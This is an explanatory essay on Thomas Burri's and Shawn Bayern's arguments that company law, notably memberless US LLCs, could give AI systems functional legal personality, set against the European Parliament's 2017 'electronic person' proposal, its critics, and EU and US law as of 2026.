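# Thomas Burri on legal personality for machines and AI

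## Thomas Burri, legal personality and the EU's internal market

Thomas Burri, a law professor at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, works on international and European law. In a few writings from 2016 to 2018, he argued that an artificial intelligence could gain the working equivalent of legal personality under existing law. Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name, for example to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies have it, and Burri argued that someone could extend it in effect to an AI system by setting up a company whose constitution makes the system's decisions the company's acts. He also argued that once one EU member state treats such a company as a person, the EU's free movement rules oblige the other member states to do so too. The European Parliament had a rival idea at the time, a new status of "electronic person"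 for advanced robots, which Burri thought unlikely to be feasible.

His training helps explain the combination. According to the University of St.Gallen's *Appointment* notice (2026), Burri studied law in Basel and Paris, took a master's degree at the College of Europe in Bruges in 2008 and a doctorate in Zurich in 2009, and came to St. Gallen as an assistant professor in 2011. He became an associate professor in 2021 and a full professor on 1 August 2026. His professorial dissertation, which the university lists as *The Greatest Possible Freedom*, dealt with the case law on free movement, so he already knew this area of law when he asked in 2017 whether an AI-run company could cross the EU's internal borders.

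Burri's writings on the subject came close together. *The Politics of Robot Autonomy*, on what people mean when they call a robot autonomous, went online in January 2017 as part of a 2016 journal issue. Bayern, Burri and colleagues worked out the company law side for four countries in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*. The paper, by six lawyers, circulated in 2016 and appeared in a journal in summer 2017. Burri summarised it on the University of Oxford law faculty's blog in November 2016 as *How to Bestow Legal Personality on Your Artificial Intelligence*. He made the EU argument alone, in *Free Movement of Algorithms* (2017), which he finished in July of that year. It came out in a research handbook in 2018, again with a summary on the Oxford blog. *International Law and Artificial Intelligence* (2017) followed in October and covers personhood as one of five topics.

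### What a legal person is

In *Legal Personhood* (2023), the Helsinki legal philosopher Visa Kurki sets out the usual understanding that legal persons are beings that hold rights or duties, or at least have the capacity to hold rights. Some scholars think a single right or duty is enough. Others require both, which awkwardly excludes infants, since they bear no duties. The dominant version in the civil-law tradition, which includes Germany and Switzerland, defines legal persons by their capacity for rights. "Capacity" here means a status, not mental ability, so even a newborn has it and can legally own a house, which adults look after.

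Human beings are natural persons. The other large class is artificial persons, of which the limited company is the most familiar. Suppose Anna runs a bakery through a company that she alone owns. The company rents the shop, owns the ovens and owes the miller for last month's flour. If the bill goes unpaid, the miller can sue the company but ordinarily cannot reach Anna's savings. If Anna sells all her shares to Ben, the company is still the tenant and the debtor. It can hold these rights and obligations without anyone having to believe that it knows anything.

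Bayern and colleagues recount that many people had assumed nineteenth-century companies legislation was not meant to cover one-owner companies. Such companies existed in practice anyway, and in *Salomon v Salomon* (1897) the English courts recognised their separate legal personality without any philosophical discussion. Bayern and colleagues expect that British law could take the same practical approach to AI-run entities. This use of the case is optimistic, because Salomon's company still had a human being behind it, and the judgment gives little guidance on a company that has nobody.

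### Three meanings of personhood

People often mean different things by "AI personhood". Burri's claim concerns private law, which governs dealings between people and businesses. His article with Bayern lists what a legal entity can do under private law: make contracts, own property, act as an agent or appoint one, and sue and be sued.

The six authors leave open whether an AI-run company would have constitutional rights. They imagine a state that expropriates such a company, refuses it a business licence or forbids it to communicate a viewpoint. A formalist court might hold that any legal entity can invoke constitutional rights, whether or not human beings are involved in it. Another court might reason that companies have such rights only because human beings act together through them, so a company without human beings has none. Or a court might consider each right separately, and protect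 the company's property while denying it free speech in an election campaign.

The line between private and constitutional personality is not entirely firm. Western courts already grant ordinary companies some constitutional rights, and the German constitution extends fundamental rights to legal persons wherever the nature of the right allows. Kurki notes that corporations in the United States even count as constitutional persons, a doctrine he calls idiosyncratic. Someone who accepts the private-law claim therefore has some reason to worry that constitutional rights might follow. Burri shares this worry and wrote on the Oxford blog that constitutional claims by AI-run companies "may be undesirable".

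Legal personality is also distinct from moral standing. Philosophers use the term moral patient for a being that matters in its own right, as an animal that can suffer plausibly does. A limited company is a legal person but not a moral patient, since winding it up can hurt only the people around it. Conversely, enslaved people in the United States before the Civil War mattered morally as much as anyone, but the law denied them the capacity to make an enforceable contract. Because legal and moral standing can each exist without the other, proof that AI systems feel nothing would not affect Burri's argument, nor does the argument support the view that AI systems deserve rights.

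### Two ways to make a machine a person

A legislature can create a new legal status that makes the robot itself a person, and decide which robots qualify and what rights and duties they get. The European Parliament had this in mind in 2017 when it asked the European Commission to consider electronic personality for advanced robots, and a group of experts opposed the idea in an open letter the following year. In the Oxford summary of his chapter, Burri (2018) argues that the EU would lack the legislative power to introduce such a status and that the consensus needed to adopt it might never form.

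The alternative requires no new legislation. An entrepreneur takes an existing company form and writes into its founding agreement that the company will act as a given AI system determines. Burri and his co-authors call this "housing" the system. In the purest version, the founder then leaves and the company continues without any members. The American law professor Shawn Bayern devised the technique for the US limited liability company, a very flexible type of business organisation, and the joint article examines how far it would work in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

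The two routes do not produce quite the same thing. When an AI system is housed in a company, the company is the legal person and the AI supplies the decisions. The software never owns anything, so if someone deletes it, the company still owns its bank account. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, carefully writes that autonomous systems may be able to "emulate" many of the private-law rights of legal persons. The joint article refers to a "functional equivalent" of legal personhood. Burri's wording is looser when he writes alone. In his first blog post he writes of bestowing legal personality on AI systems, and in his chapter he writes of "artificially intelligent persons". This convenient shorthand makes the claim sound bigger than it is, because an artificially intelligent person, in his sense, is in practice a company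 with an AI system inside it.

### The internal market and the freedom of establishment

The argument so far needs only one country's law. The European part starts from the internal market, the EU's common economic area. The EU law scholar Garben (2021) quotes the treaty's definition of this market as "an area without internal frontiers" in which goods, persons, services and capital move freely. Lawyers call these the four freedoms.

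Burri relies on the freedom of establishment, the right of people and companies from one member state to set up and do business in another. Establishment requires a lasting presence, such as a shop, a branch or a subsidiary, so posting a parcel or sending a consultant across the border for a week does not count. For example, a baker from Vienna may move to Lyon and open a bakery on the same terms as a French baker, or she may stay in Vienna and have her Austrian company open a branch in Lyon.

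The company's case raises a difficulty that Anna's does not, because the company exists only under Austrian law. If French courts could disregard its legal status, the company could not sign a lease in Lyon or sue a customer who failed to pay, and its right to set up in France would be worthless. The freedom of establishment therefore includes a duty of mutual recognition, which requires a member state to accept a legal status that a company has validly acquired in another. Burri finds this duty in a line of judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, all of which concerned ordinary companies with people in them.

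A member state may restrict this freedom if it has a justification, which roughly means that the restriction serves a legitimate public aim and goes no further than necessary. On Burri's reading, a state could, for instance, require an AI-run company that no human controls to name a natural person who will answer for its crimes, but it could not refuse to recognise the company altogether.

Company law is largely national, and member states differ in what they allow. If Burri is right, though, a single permissive member state is enough, because a company formed there can do business in all the others. That state's company law would then settle most of the question of legal personality for AI, even in countries whose parliaments had never considered it.

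### A description of the law

The company law article takes no position on whether AI-run companies would be good for society; its authors state, "We do not aim here to be normative." They say they write for readers who are "interested in, encouraged by, or alarmed at" the prospect of such companies, and they give the alarmed readers reasons for concern. Their method stretches rules that legislators designed for winding up companies or passing them to heirs, and they ask whether anyone should be allowed to stretch them forever. They also worry that managers may grow complacent and leave a useful system in charge by default, with programmers as the only people who have real influence over it.

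However, the article is presented as a "blueprint" for entrepreneurs, among others, and sets out the steps in numbered order, which goes a little beyond neutral reporting, whatever its authors intend. Burri also clearly enjoys the technique's ingenuity. His endorsement of Bayern's *Autonomous Organizations*, a book on the same technique, praises it as "a testimony to the versatility and innovation of private law". He is writing there as a lawyer who admires good legal craft, and in a book endorsement, where strong praise is expected.

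Burri uses stronger language when he writes alone. He says that recognition of AI-run companies is "mandatory" and that member states are "precluded" from acting against them except in narrow circumstances. These are still claims about what the law now requires, and a person can hold them while wishing the law were different. He comes closest to a recommendation in a section heading in *International Law and Artificial Intelligence*, where he writes that the law "must be reviewed" as AI entities with legal personality emerge. Such a review could equally lead lawmakers to deny AI entities legal personality.

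*The Politics of Robot Autonomy* shows where this detachment comes from. Burri contrasts a technical understanding of a robot's autonomy, based on what code can achieve today, with a philosophical one, which involves anticipating what robots will become. He saw both in practice. In June 2015 he questioned engineers in California at the finals of the Darpa Robotics Challenge, a robot contest run by a US military research agency. Carnegie Mellon University's operators gave their robot general instructions, and it planned and carried out the movements itself. A team from Bonn told him they had built very little autonomy into their robot because the contest hardly rewarded it. Their robot led after the first day, having completed seven of eight tasks in 34 minutes. In Geneva, meanwhile, diplomats were discussing lethal autonomous weapons, and the campaigners who had pushed for the talks were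 warning of fully autonomous machines that they themselves said did not exist yet.

Burri writes that neither understanding is "necessarily truer" than the other and that each has its own justification.

The company law work also does not require anyone to decide whether a system really thinks, because Burri and his co-authors define autonomous systems broadly, to include advanced software, AI and other rule-driven arrangements. One of their examples is an online storage service that takes payments, rents space from larger providers and handles its customers entirely by fixed rules. The legal mechanism works the same way however clever the system is, so Burri avoids the debate about machine minds that defeats much writing about robot rights. His argument therefore has little to do with intelligence. On his and his co-authors' reading of US law, almost any set of rules, even a thermostat's,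 could get a company of its own.

The nature of the system matters again when it comes to human control. In *Free Movement of Algorithms*, the degree of control that natural persons have over an AI-run company is a "key variable" because it decides when a member state may take measures against the company. Burri kept working on control, and the University of St.Gallen's *Professur für Völker- und Europarecht* page lists two papers from 2023 that he co-wrote, one comparing how predictable AI systems and humans are in a practical task and the other on "meaningful human control" of AI in security. If control proves hard to establish or measure, it will also be hard to apply his chapter's distinction between companies a state must leave alone and companies it may regulate.

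He also returned to the Parliament's robotics resolution in *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), where he treats it as an early expression of ethical norms that later entered the Commission's proposal for an AI Act. The university's promotion notice of August 2026 describes work on international courts, the law and ethics of intelligent technologies, and a competition to test whether the EU's AI legislation is workable. Personhood is not listed, but the notice is weak evidence of what he now thinks about a question he wrote on nine years earlier.

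## The European Parliament's electronic persons and the objections to them

### From the 2016 draft to the 2017 resolution

The idea of electronic persons came out of the Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs, which set up a working group on robotics and AI in January 2015. Mady Delvaux, a Social Democrat from Luxembourg, was responsible for the committee's draft, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, dated 31 May 2016. The draft mainly concerned compensation. If a robot learns from its own experience and then injures someone in a way nobody could have foreseen, the victim may be unable to show that the manufacturer, owner or user is liable. Delvaux wanted the European Commission to explore several remedies. The last on her list was a status of electronic person for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, "with specific rights and obligations", including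 a duty to make good any damage they caused.

She also imagined compensation funds that could hold a robot's investments, gifts and payments for its services. Fortune's *Robots Could Soon Be Classified as ‘Electronic Persons’ in Europe* (2016), a Reuters story, opened with the prospect of owners paying social security for their robots, and the German engineering industry objected that the plan came too early. A study from the European Parliament's own Policy Department recommended resisting calls for a legal personality "based on science fiction".

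The full Parliament adopted a milder text on 16 February 2017, by 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* summary. The electronic person appears in paragraph 59(f) of the resolution, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). Members had postponed it to "the long run" and deleted the "specific rights and obligations", leaving only the duty to make good any damage. They also deleted the reference to the robot's investments and earnings, apparently in some haste, because the adopted text still calls for a fund that would "not only" guarantee compensation, without the "but also" that should follow.

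In a less noticed change, members reversed Delvaux's proposal on robots that learn. Under the draft, the more autonomous a robot was, the less responsible other parties should be, which would leave a gap in responsibility for an electronic person to fill. Under the amended text, greater autonomy increases the responsibility of the robot's trainer. Members added that, at least for now, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

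The Parliament cannot normally initiate EU legislation, but it can ask the Commission for a proposal. In the resolution, it asked for a directive on robotics and civil law. It wanted the Commission to consider electronic personality when assessing the future law's impact, alongside compulsory insurance, compensation funds and a register of robots. The resolution therefore did not create electronic persons or ask the Commission to create them.

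The status would probably also have excluded a program that exists only on rented servers, because the Parliament's definition of a smart robot requires "at least a minor physical support". The company route that Burri prefers has no such requirement.

### Burri's doubts about EU power

Burri states both of his objections, the missing legislative power and the doubtful consensus, in one sentence of his Oxford summary. He also attributes the proposal to a report of 31 May 2016. That report was only Delvaux's draft, and the Parliament had long since adopted the softer version when Burri wrote the summary. In the chapter's abstract, he says only that e-personhood "runs into serious doubts".

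He names no treaty articles in either text. Such doubts usually rest on two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), though his own reasoning may differ in some details. The EU can legislate only where the treaties give it the power. Article 114 lets it bring national laws closer together for the internal market, with the support of a qualified majority of governments, roughly 55% of the member states with 65% of the population. Article 352 lets the EU act when it needs to reach a treaty objective and no other article gives it the power, but every government must agree. start-up.ro points out that using Article 352 also triggers national procedures, for example in Germany.

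The Parliament named Article 114 as the basis for its robotics directive because, according to Delvaux's draft, member states were developing different laws on robots, and she expected the differences to obstruct the technology's development across borders.

The Parliament had already lost a similar argument. In 2003 the EU was about to create the European Cooperative Society, a legal form for cooperatives operating across the EU. According to the European Parliament's *Statute for a European cooperative society* (2003), members voted 440 to 12 to base it on what is now Article 114, which would have made the Parliament a co-legislator. The governments instead used the fallback article, which only required them to consult the Parliament, and the Parliament took them to the Court of Justice.

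The Parliament lost case C-436/03 in May 2006. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), the Court reasoned that the regulation "leaves unchanged the different national laws already in existence" and creates a new form of cooperative in addition to the national ones. Because the regulation did not bring the national laws closer together, the predecessor of Article 114 could not be its legal basis. Gros Verheyde gives the same account of the judgment.

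An electronic person would be much like the cooperative. The EU would add a new kind of legal person to those that national law already recognises, leaving German companies and French associations unchanged. If that rules out Article 114, the EU could still use Article 352, which requires unanimity. Burri's statement that the EU would lack the power is therefore a little too strong, since the EU has created legal forms under this fallback article before. His two objections are stronger when combined, because without the majority procedure the EU needs a consensus that it is unlikely to get. The Commission's 2008 proposal for a European private company failed politically under the unanimity requirement.

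A directive might get round the 2006 ruling. The cooperative was created by a regulation that left national law alone, whereas the Parliament asked for a directive, which obliges member states to change their own laws. A directive that made them all give robots the same national status would at least resemble approximation. Its supporters would still have to show that differences between national laws were obstructing the market or were likely to, which would have been hard in 2017, when no member state had electronic persons. Sybe de Vries, an EU lawyer at Utrecht, took a similar view at a seminar in May 2018. According to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), he said that Article 114 might be available in future, but that an entirely new civil law regime for robots would be difficult to achieve.

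The limits of Article 114 are in dispute again in 2026. On 18 March the Commission proposed "EU Inc.", a new business form based on that article (EPRS 2026). It would need only a qualified majority in the Council, where the governments vote (SwissCore, *28th Regime?*). But Agence Europe reports that in 2025 the Council's legal service rejected Article 114 as a basis for a proposed European association. A group of company law experts considers the legal basis of EU Inc. shaky too (Verfassungsblog 2026). If EU Inc. is adopted and survives any court challenge, Burri's doubt about legislative power will lose much of its force. Electronic persons would still need a majority, and governments that want a simpler company for start-ups have no obvious reason to want legal personality for robots.

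### The open letter of April 2018

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, objected to the idea itself. In March 2018, while the Commission was drafting its first AI strategy, she wrote an open letter asking it not to create electronic persons. In her call for signatures, published as SIDO Lyon's *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (2018), she warned that the strategy could include legal personality for autonomous robots. Hansens reports in *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* that 162 experts had signed by 13 April. By 8 June, 257 had signed.

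The signatories first dispute a factual assumption made by supporters of electronic personality, that nobody could prove who is liable when a self-learning robot does harm. They say it rests on "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots", as The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* quotes them. That was a fair description of robots in 2018, but it is weaker as an argument of principle, because the Parliament had left the status for the long run and machines have since become far more capable. The better reply is that autonomy alone does not make it impossible to find the people responsible. At the Utrecht seminar, Roeland de Bruijn and Madeleine de Cock Buning argued that it was still possible to trace the human involvement in what a robot does.

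The letter's signatories then reject each existing model of legal personality for robots. In the passage that Gizmodo quotes, they argue that a robot whose status followed the model of the natural person would hold human rights, such as rights to dignity, remuneration and citizenship. They believe this would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. However, the Parliament had not proposed the natural person as its model. Companies hold property and pay damages without acquiring citizenship, and a legislature could limit a robot's status in the same way.

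The signatories reject the company as a model because a legal entity "implies the existence of natural persons behind it to represent it", in UP' Magazine's translation. They reject the trust for a similar reason, since a human trustee would still have to manage the robot. This part of the letter matters most for Burri, because he and his co-authors claim that in some legal systems a company can go on without any people behind it. If they are right, the signatories have described how companies normally work rather than a legal requirement. The signatories could still make the separate argument that the law ought to require people.

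At most, these objections show that robots do not fit the existing models. The Parliament had asked about a specific new status, and the resolution's preamble raised the question of a new category "with its own specific features and implications". To rule out a new category as well, the signatories need their more general view, quoted by Euronews (2018), that electronic personality would be "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". One signatory gave a plainer reason in TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018), saying that the creators of AI are solely responsible for what it does.

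Delvaux answered on 13 April that the Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to study the implications of a legal status. She said that the critics had read only part of her report, and that she herself preferred to put liability on the person best placed to prevent the risk. She was right about the adopted text, but the critics' alarm had some basis, because her draft had included unspecified rights for robots and payments for their services.

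Burri's objections predate the letter, since the later of his two texts, the Oxford summary, dates from January 2018. A treaty amendment or a unanimous vote would overcome his objections, whereas the signatories would oppose electronic persons however the EU adopted them. Burri's objections also concern only the EU's powers, and a member state would not need Article 114 or Article 352 to create electronic persons in its own civil law. But the signatories' argument about legal entities would count against a company without people wherever it was founded.

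The Commission did not take up the idea in its AI strategy of April 2018. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019) called the strategy a "blocking wall", at least for now. The trade magazine Lawyer Monthly reported that the Commission had refused the Parliament's request.

### Would personality help the victims?

The AI researcher Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had made a more careful case against synthetic persons in 2017. They accept that a legislature could make a robot a legal person, since legal personality is a fiction that serves legal purposes. A legislature can also grant some rights and duties and withhold others. New Zealand, for example, gave the Whanganui River legal personality mainly so that nobody could own it. Bryson and her co-authors ask whether giving robots such a status would make people better off, and conclude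 that it would not.

Their main worry is accountability. A legal duty is worth little if nobody can enforce it, and the three authors warn of legal persons that can be held accountable but have no money, or that have plenty of money but can't be held accountable. Suppose a delivery robot that is an electronic person breaks a pedestrian's leg. She can sue the robot, but if it owns nothing, the judgment is worthless. If the manufacturer can say that the robot is responsible, she is worse off than if the robot had no legal status. The Parliament's list included insurance and a fund to prevent this, but if an insurer pays her, the robot's legal personality seems to add nothing.

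Bryson has since become more categorical. In a May 2026 post, *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, Bryson argues that anything people can manufacture and quickly copy would become "just a vector of power for capital" if given responsibility. The worry also applies to AI-run companies, since one owner could found many of them.

The Brussels law professors Papakonstantinou and de Hert, in *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, think personality would help victims. An AI product may reach its user through a chain of developers, suppliers and operators in several countries, and an injured person may need costly experts to find out which of them is liable. If the AI were a "digital person", the victim would know immediately whom to sue. They add that human consciousness is irrelevant, because companies have none, and that each field of law, from tax to employment,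 could have its own rules for digital persons, as it does for companies.

They concede that some businesses might use the status to escape liability, perhaps with self-driving cars, and that it should be unavailable in those cases. This is a large concession, because victims most need someone to sue when they are seriously injured. A legislature can also give victims a single defendant by making the operator liable and letting it recover the money from others in the chain. Convenience for victims is therefore a good reason to simplify liability but a weak reason to create a new kind of person.

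### The law in 2026

Papakonstantinou and de Hert were responding to the Parliament's change of mind. In October 2020 it adopted three resolutions on AI, covering ethics, civil liability and intellectual property, and rejected legal personality. In the civil liability resolution, members considered legal personality unnecessary because harm from AI systems nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. They wanted any reform to start by clarifying that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience". In the intellectual property resolution, they feared that personality for AI would reduce incentives for human creators.

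Later legislation takes the same approach. The AI Act of 2024 puts its obligations on the people and organisations that develop, supply or use AI systems, and gives the systems no rights or duties. The Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI liability directive would have made it easier for victims to prove their claims against those people and organisations, but the Commission abandoned it in 2025 for lack of agreement. A revised product liability directive, which expressly covers software, applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026.

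Pizzetti (2025), in *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood*, concludes that EU law treats even the most advanced AI systems as mere products. He would prefer an intermediate status of "legal agentivity" for the most sophisticated systems, which would recognise that they can act in legal transactions without treating them as equal to human beings. No EU institution has proposed such a status. The EU has refused to make AI systems persons, but national company law still largely determines who or what may take a company's decisions.

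## How existing company law could give an AI system legal personality

### Bayern's technique

Burri's company route goes back to an essay about Bitcoin, *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014). Bayern pointed out that Bitcoin makes it easier for software to do business on its own account, without a bank. He suggested that a limited liability company (LLC) with no members would be a useful legal form for such software. An LLC's members are its owners, and their operating agreement sets the rules for running the company.

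US law lets the members put almost anything into this agreement, including a provision that whatever a particular computer system does counts as an act of the company. Bayern and colleagues call this the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle". The idea is less strange than its name suggests. In an interview with Cambridge University Press, Bayern mentions a colleague whose pay rise was set by a bulk computer process. The rise was binding, even though possibly no human knew the exact figure. However, a person must be able to prove the system's output or state to a court.

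Suppose Clara wants to house the six authors' online storage service in a company of its own. She needs five steps:

1. Clara forms an LLC by filing the usual papers with a US state. She is its only member and runs it herself, without appointing managers.
2. She and the company enter into an operating agreement.
3. The agreement provides that the company will act as the storage software determines. When the software accepts a customer's payment, the company owes that customer storage. When it reserves disk space from Amazon or Oracle, the company owes the bill.
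4. Clara transfers the service's equipment to the company. In a later version Bayern adds any intellectual property in the software, since she could otherwise use her copyright to interfere with it.
5. Clara withdraws, and the company has no members.

The company still owns the equipment, and a customer who loses files can sue it. It then needs a lawyer, because a defendant who does not respond can lose by default. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) suggests that the founder could retain a lawyer from the start, with authority only to defend lawsuits.

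LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, estimates that a simple business of this kind could run on a computer costing a few hundred dollars and might support itself within months. Because simple software cannot adapt, the business would last only while its circumstances stayed much the same. The software's intelligence therefore affects how long the company stays in business, but not whether it legally exists.

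The choice of an LLC matters because an ordinary American corporation must have human managers, whereas other kinds of firm may have legal persons as managers, according to *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, an article in the Northwestern University Law Review. The article recommends keeping that division and allowing AI managers only in private firms that are not corporations, because corporations are usually bigger and their failures harm other people more.

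### Whether an LLC can do without members

Lawyers disagree about whether the company survives Clara's departure. More than twenty US states base their LLC laws on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act. Under its standard rule, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. New York allows 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides. *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern 2019) treats both as default rules, which apply only if the members have not agreed otherwise. On that reading, Clara could write into the agreement that the company never dissolves for lack of members.

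The American lawyer Matthew Scherer rejects this reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", and Scherer concludes that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless" (quoted by Bayern). He also expects courts to reject as absurd any reading of the statutes that leaves a machine in charge of a company with no members.

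Bayern replies that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that a later section of the statute provides for companies that have lost all their members. Virginia even allows an LLC to start without members. The model statute lists the dissolution rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and the 90-day rule is not among them.

The wording of the rules favours Bayern, particularly in the model statute, but their purpose favours Scherer. The 90-day and 180-day periods give a company time to find a new member, and the rules on starting without members serve "shelf" companies, which are formed in advance and left unused until needed. A judge could accept that the members may lengthen the period and still reject a period that never ends. LoPucki calls Bayern's reading "questionable".

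Bayern has another method that avoids the problem. Clara forms two LLCs with the same operating agreement, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company now has one member, so neither breaks a rule against memberless companies. In an ordinary corporation, shares held in a circle like this carry no votes, but LLC statutes typically have no such restriction. LoPucki accepts that the method works. Scherer apparently does too, since Bayern quotes him as finding no provisions that would "obviously prevent or even discourage such a setup".

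This agreement matters more for Burri's argument than the dispute over the 90 days, because the argument requires a company that carries out an AI system's decisions without human control. It makes little difference whether that company has no member or has a member that is itself an empty company.

An LLC can also have human members who cannot change it. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, mostly strangers to one another, whose agreement allows no changes unless 990 consent. If the founder pays 20 of them to vote no on everything, at most 980 can ever vote yes.

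A court that disliked such arrangements might rarely see one, because operating agreements are private. Bayern imagines a robot-run LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out about the robot and sue. He asks what legal wrong they have suffered, and whether the seller should get the house back and keep the money too. These objections are strong against the neighbours' suit but weaker against a state that wants to dissolve the company, and Bayern accepts that a state could try.

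### Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom

Burri and his five co-authors found nothing as flexible as the LLC in Germany, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Germany matters most for Burri's argument about the internal market, because Switzerland never joined the EU and the United Kingdom left in 2020.

The closest German form is the GmbH, the country's limited liability company. German law has allowed a GmbH with a single member since 1980, and the company can lose that member, for instance by inheriting its own shares when the member dies. Lawyers have argued about the resulting *Kein-Mann-GmbH*, or no-man company, since 1915. Some hold that it cannot lawfully exist and others that it can last indefinitely, but the prevailing opinion is that it can exist only for a transitional period before it is dissolved.

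One argument against allowing a company to exist permanently without members is that it would have nobody to take decisions. Bayern and colleagues offer the ingenious reply that an autonomous system can take them. But German lawyers also object that a permanent memberless company would let founders evade the law on foundations, which better software would not prevent.

A GmbH must also have a human director. Some lawyers consider this rule unconstitutional, but in January 2016 Germany's Constitutional Court upheld a similar one. Even a successful challenge would open the post to other companies but not to software.

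The authors conclude that a GmbH with an AI system inside needs a human member, which is probably too strict. They read the German statute as requiring the single member to be a natural person, but LoPucki finds that artificial entities can own a GmbH, as they do in any German corporate group. Clara's pair of American LLCs could therefore own one, leaving the director as the only human in it.

The authors rule out the ordinary Swiss company forms, since a Swiss company may not own all its own shares and its directors must be human. The foundation is more promising because it never has members. It is a fund that someone dedicates to a purpose, such as a public garden. It would suit the authors' second example well, in which the founder of a digital archive, modelled on the Internet Archive, trusts software more than people to preserve the collection forever.

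A Swiss foundation still needs human trustees, normally at least three, and a public authority supervises it permanently. Trustees who simply defer to the software risk liability for its decisions. The foundation must also benefit someone, so one that ran an AI system purely for the system's own sake might be unlawful. This restriction would probably frustrate few founders. In his own earlier paper on Swiss law, *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, Daniel Häusermann, one of the six authors, expects more demand for AI-run entities that make profits or do charitable work than for entities with no human beneficiaries.

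British companies need at least one human director, so Burri and his co-authors turn to the limited liability partnership (LLP), which needs no directors. An LLP must have two members, and a member who knowingly keeps it going alone for more than six months becomes personally liable for its debts. But if both members leave at the same time, no member is left to be liable, and no rule automatically ends the partnership.

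The partnership would still be fragile. A creditor could ask a court to wind it up even if it were solvent. Nobody could sign its accounts, and the registrar might eventually strike it off as inactive. The authors prefer a version in which two companies stay on as members and agree to treat the system's acts as the partnership's own. If those are British companies, each has a human director, so people are still involved, one level up.

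LoPucki looked for the most permissive form of company in each of eight jurisdictions, including Britain, Germany and Switzerland, and found that none permits memberless entities. This does not refute the six authors' arguments about the British LLP or the Swiss foundation, because LoPucki examined the ordinary company in Britain and the LLC in Switzerland. All eight jurisdictions allow artificial entities to own companies, but five, including Germany and Switzerland, require a human to act for the company.

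LoPucki nevertheless claims that algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of most types of entity in most countries. The claim depends on nominee directors, people who lend their names to companies for a fee and follow the client's instructions. The busiest have each held more than 4,000 directorships. Such a director would hardly notice whether the instructions came from a person or a program. But the director remains legally responsible, so an injured customer has someone to sue, and the director has a reason to charge more or refuse the work.

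The experts who signed the 2018 open letter assumed that natural persons always stand behind a legal entity. This is broadly right for Germany and Switzerland, if it means that a human must hold an office. It does not hold for the American LLC, where two companies can own each other and follow a program. The proposed EU Inc. would weaken the signatories' position in Europe only if its final rules did not require a human director. With that requirement, an AI system would have no more independence in an EU Inc. than in a GmbH.

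### Problems after the founder leaves

The six authors think that whether an AI-run company has constitutional rights may depend on when the question reaches a court. A German litigant could invoke human dignity to prevent such a company from being formed. The authors consider an early ban unlikely because AI develops in small steps, with no obvious moment to impose one. Courts might instead wait and annul particular acts of the company as contrary to public morals.

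The permanent use of winding-up rules, which Burri also questions on the Oxford blog, is a more practical problem. These rules keep a company in existence after its people have gone so that creditors can collect their money. It is unclear how far a company that is winding up may make new contracts, and a storage service needs new customers to survive. The pair of LLCs avoids this problem because neither company is winding up.

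After Clara leaves, no human being can amend the operating agreement if Amazon changes the way it sells storage or if she set the wrong price. The company would have to hire a programmer to alter the software, and could end up under that programmer's control. Company law imposes duties on managers because they control other people's money, but it barely addresses a programmer who controls that money without the title of manager.

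An AI system can also gain power in a company that keeps all its human directors. Bayern and colleagues suggest watching how often directors consult the system, what they ask it, and how often they cite its answers to justify decisions. They compare directors who defer to the system with the driver of a self-driving car, who cannot always be relied on to intervene after hours of doing nothing. The manager's existing duty of care may be enough to address the problem, though Bayern and colleagues expect that courts will need more than one dispute to work out how. This shift of power is the most immediate of their concerns because it requires no unusual legal technique and the European rules on human directors do not prevent it.

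### Experiments and bans in the United States

Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a student law clinic that studied Wyoming's rules for decentralised autonomous organisations, which run on blockchain software and can register as LLCs. The clinic explored whether an AI system could be the managing member of one or hold a membership interest. Either arrangement would go further than Bayern's, because a member has to be a person of some kind. In his version, the AI system holds no position, and the operating agreement gives effect to what it does.

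Legislators in twelve US states have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022, according to *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, 2026). Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted theirs. Idaho's law came before ChatGPT and was aimed mainly at rights for nature and animals rather than AI. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026).

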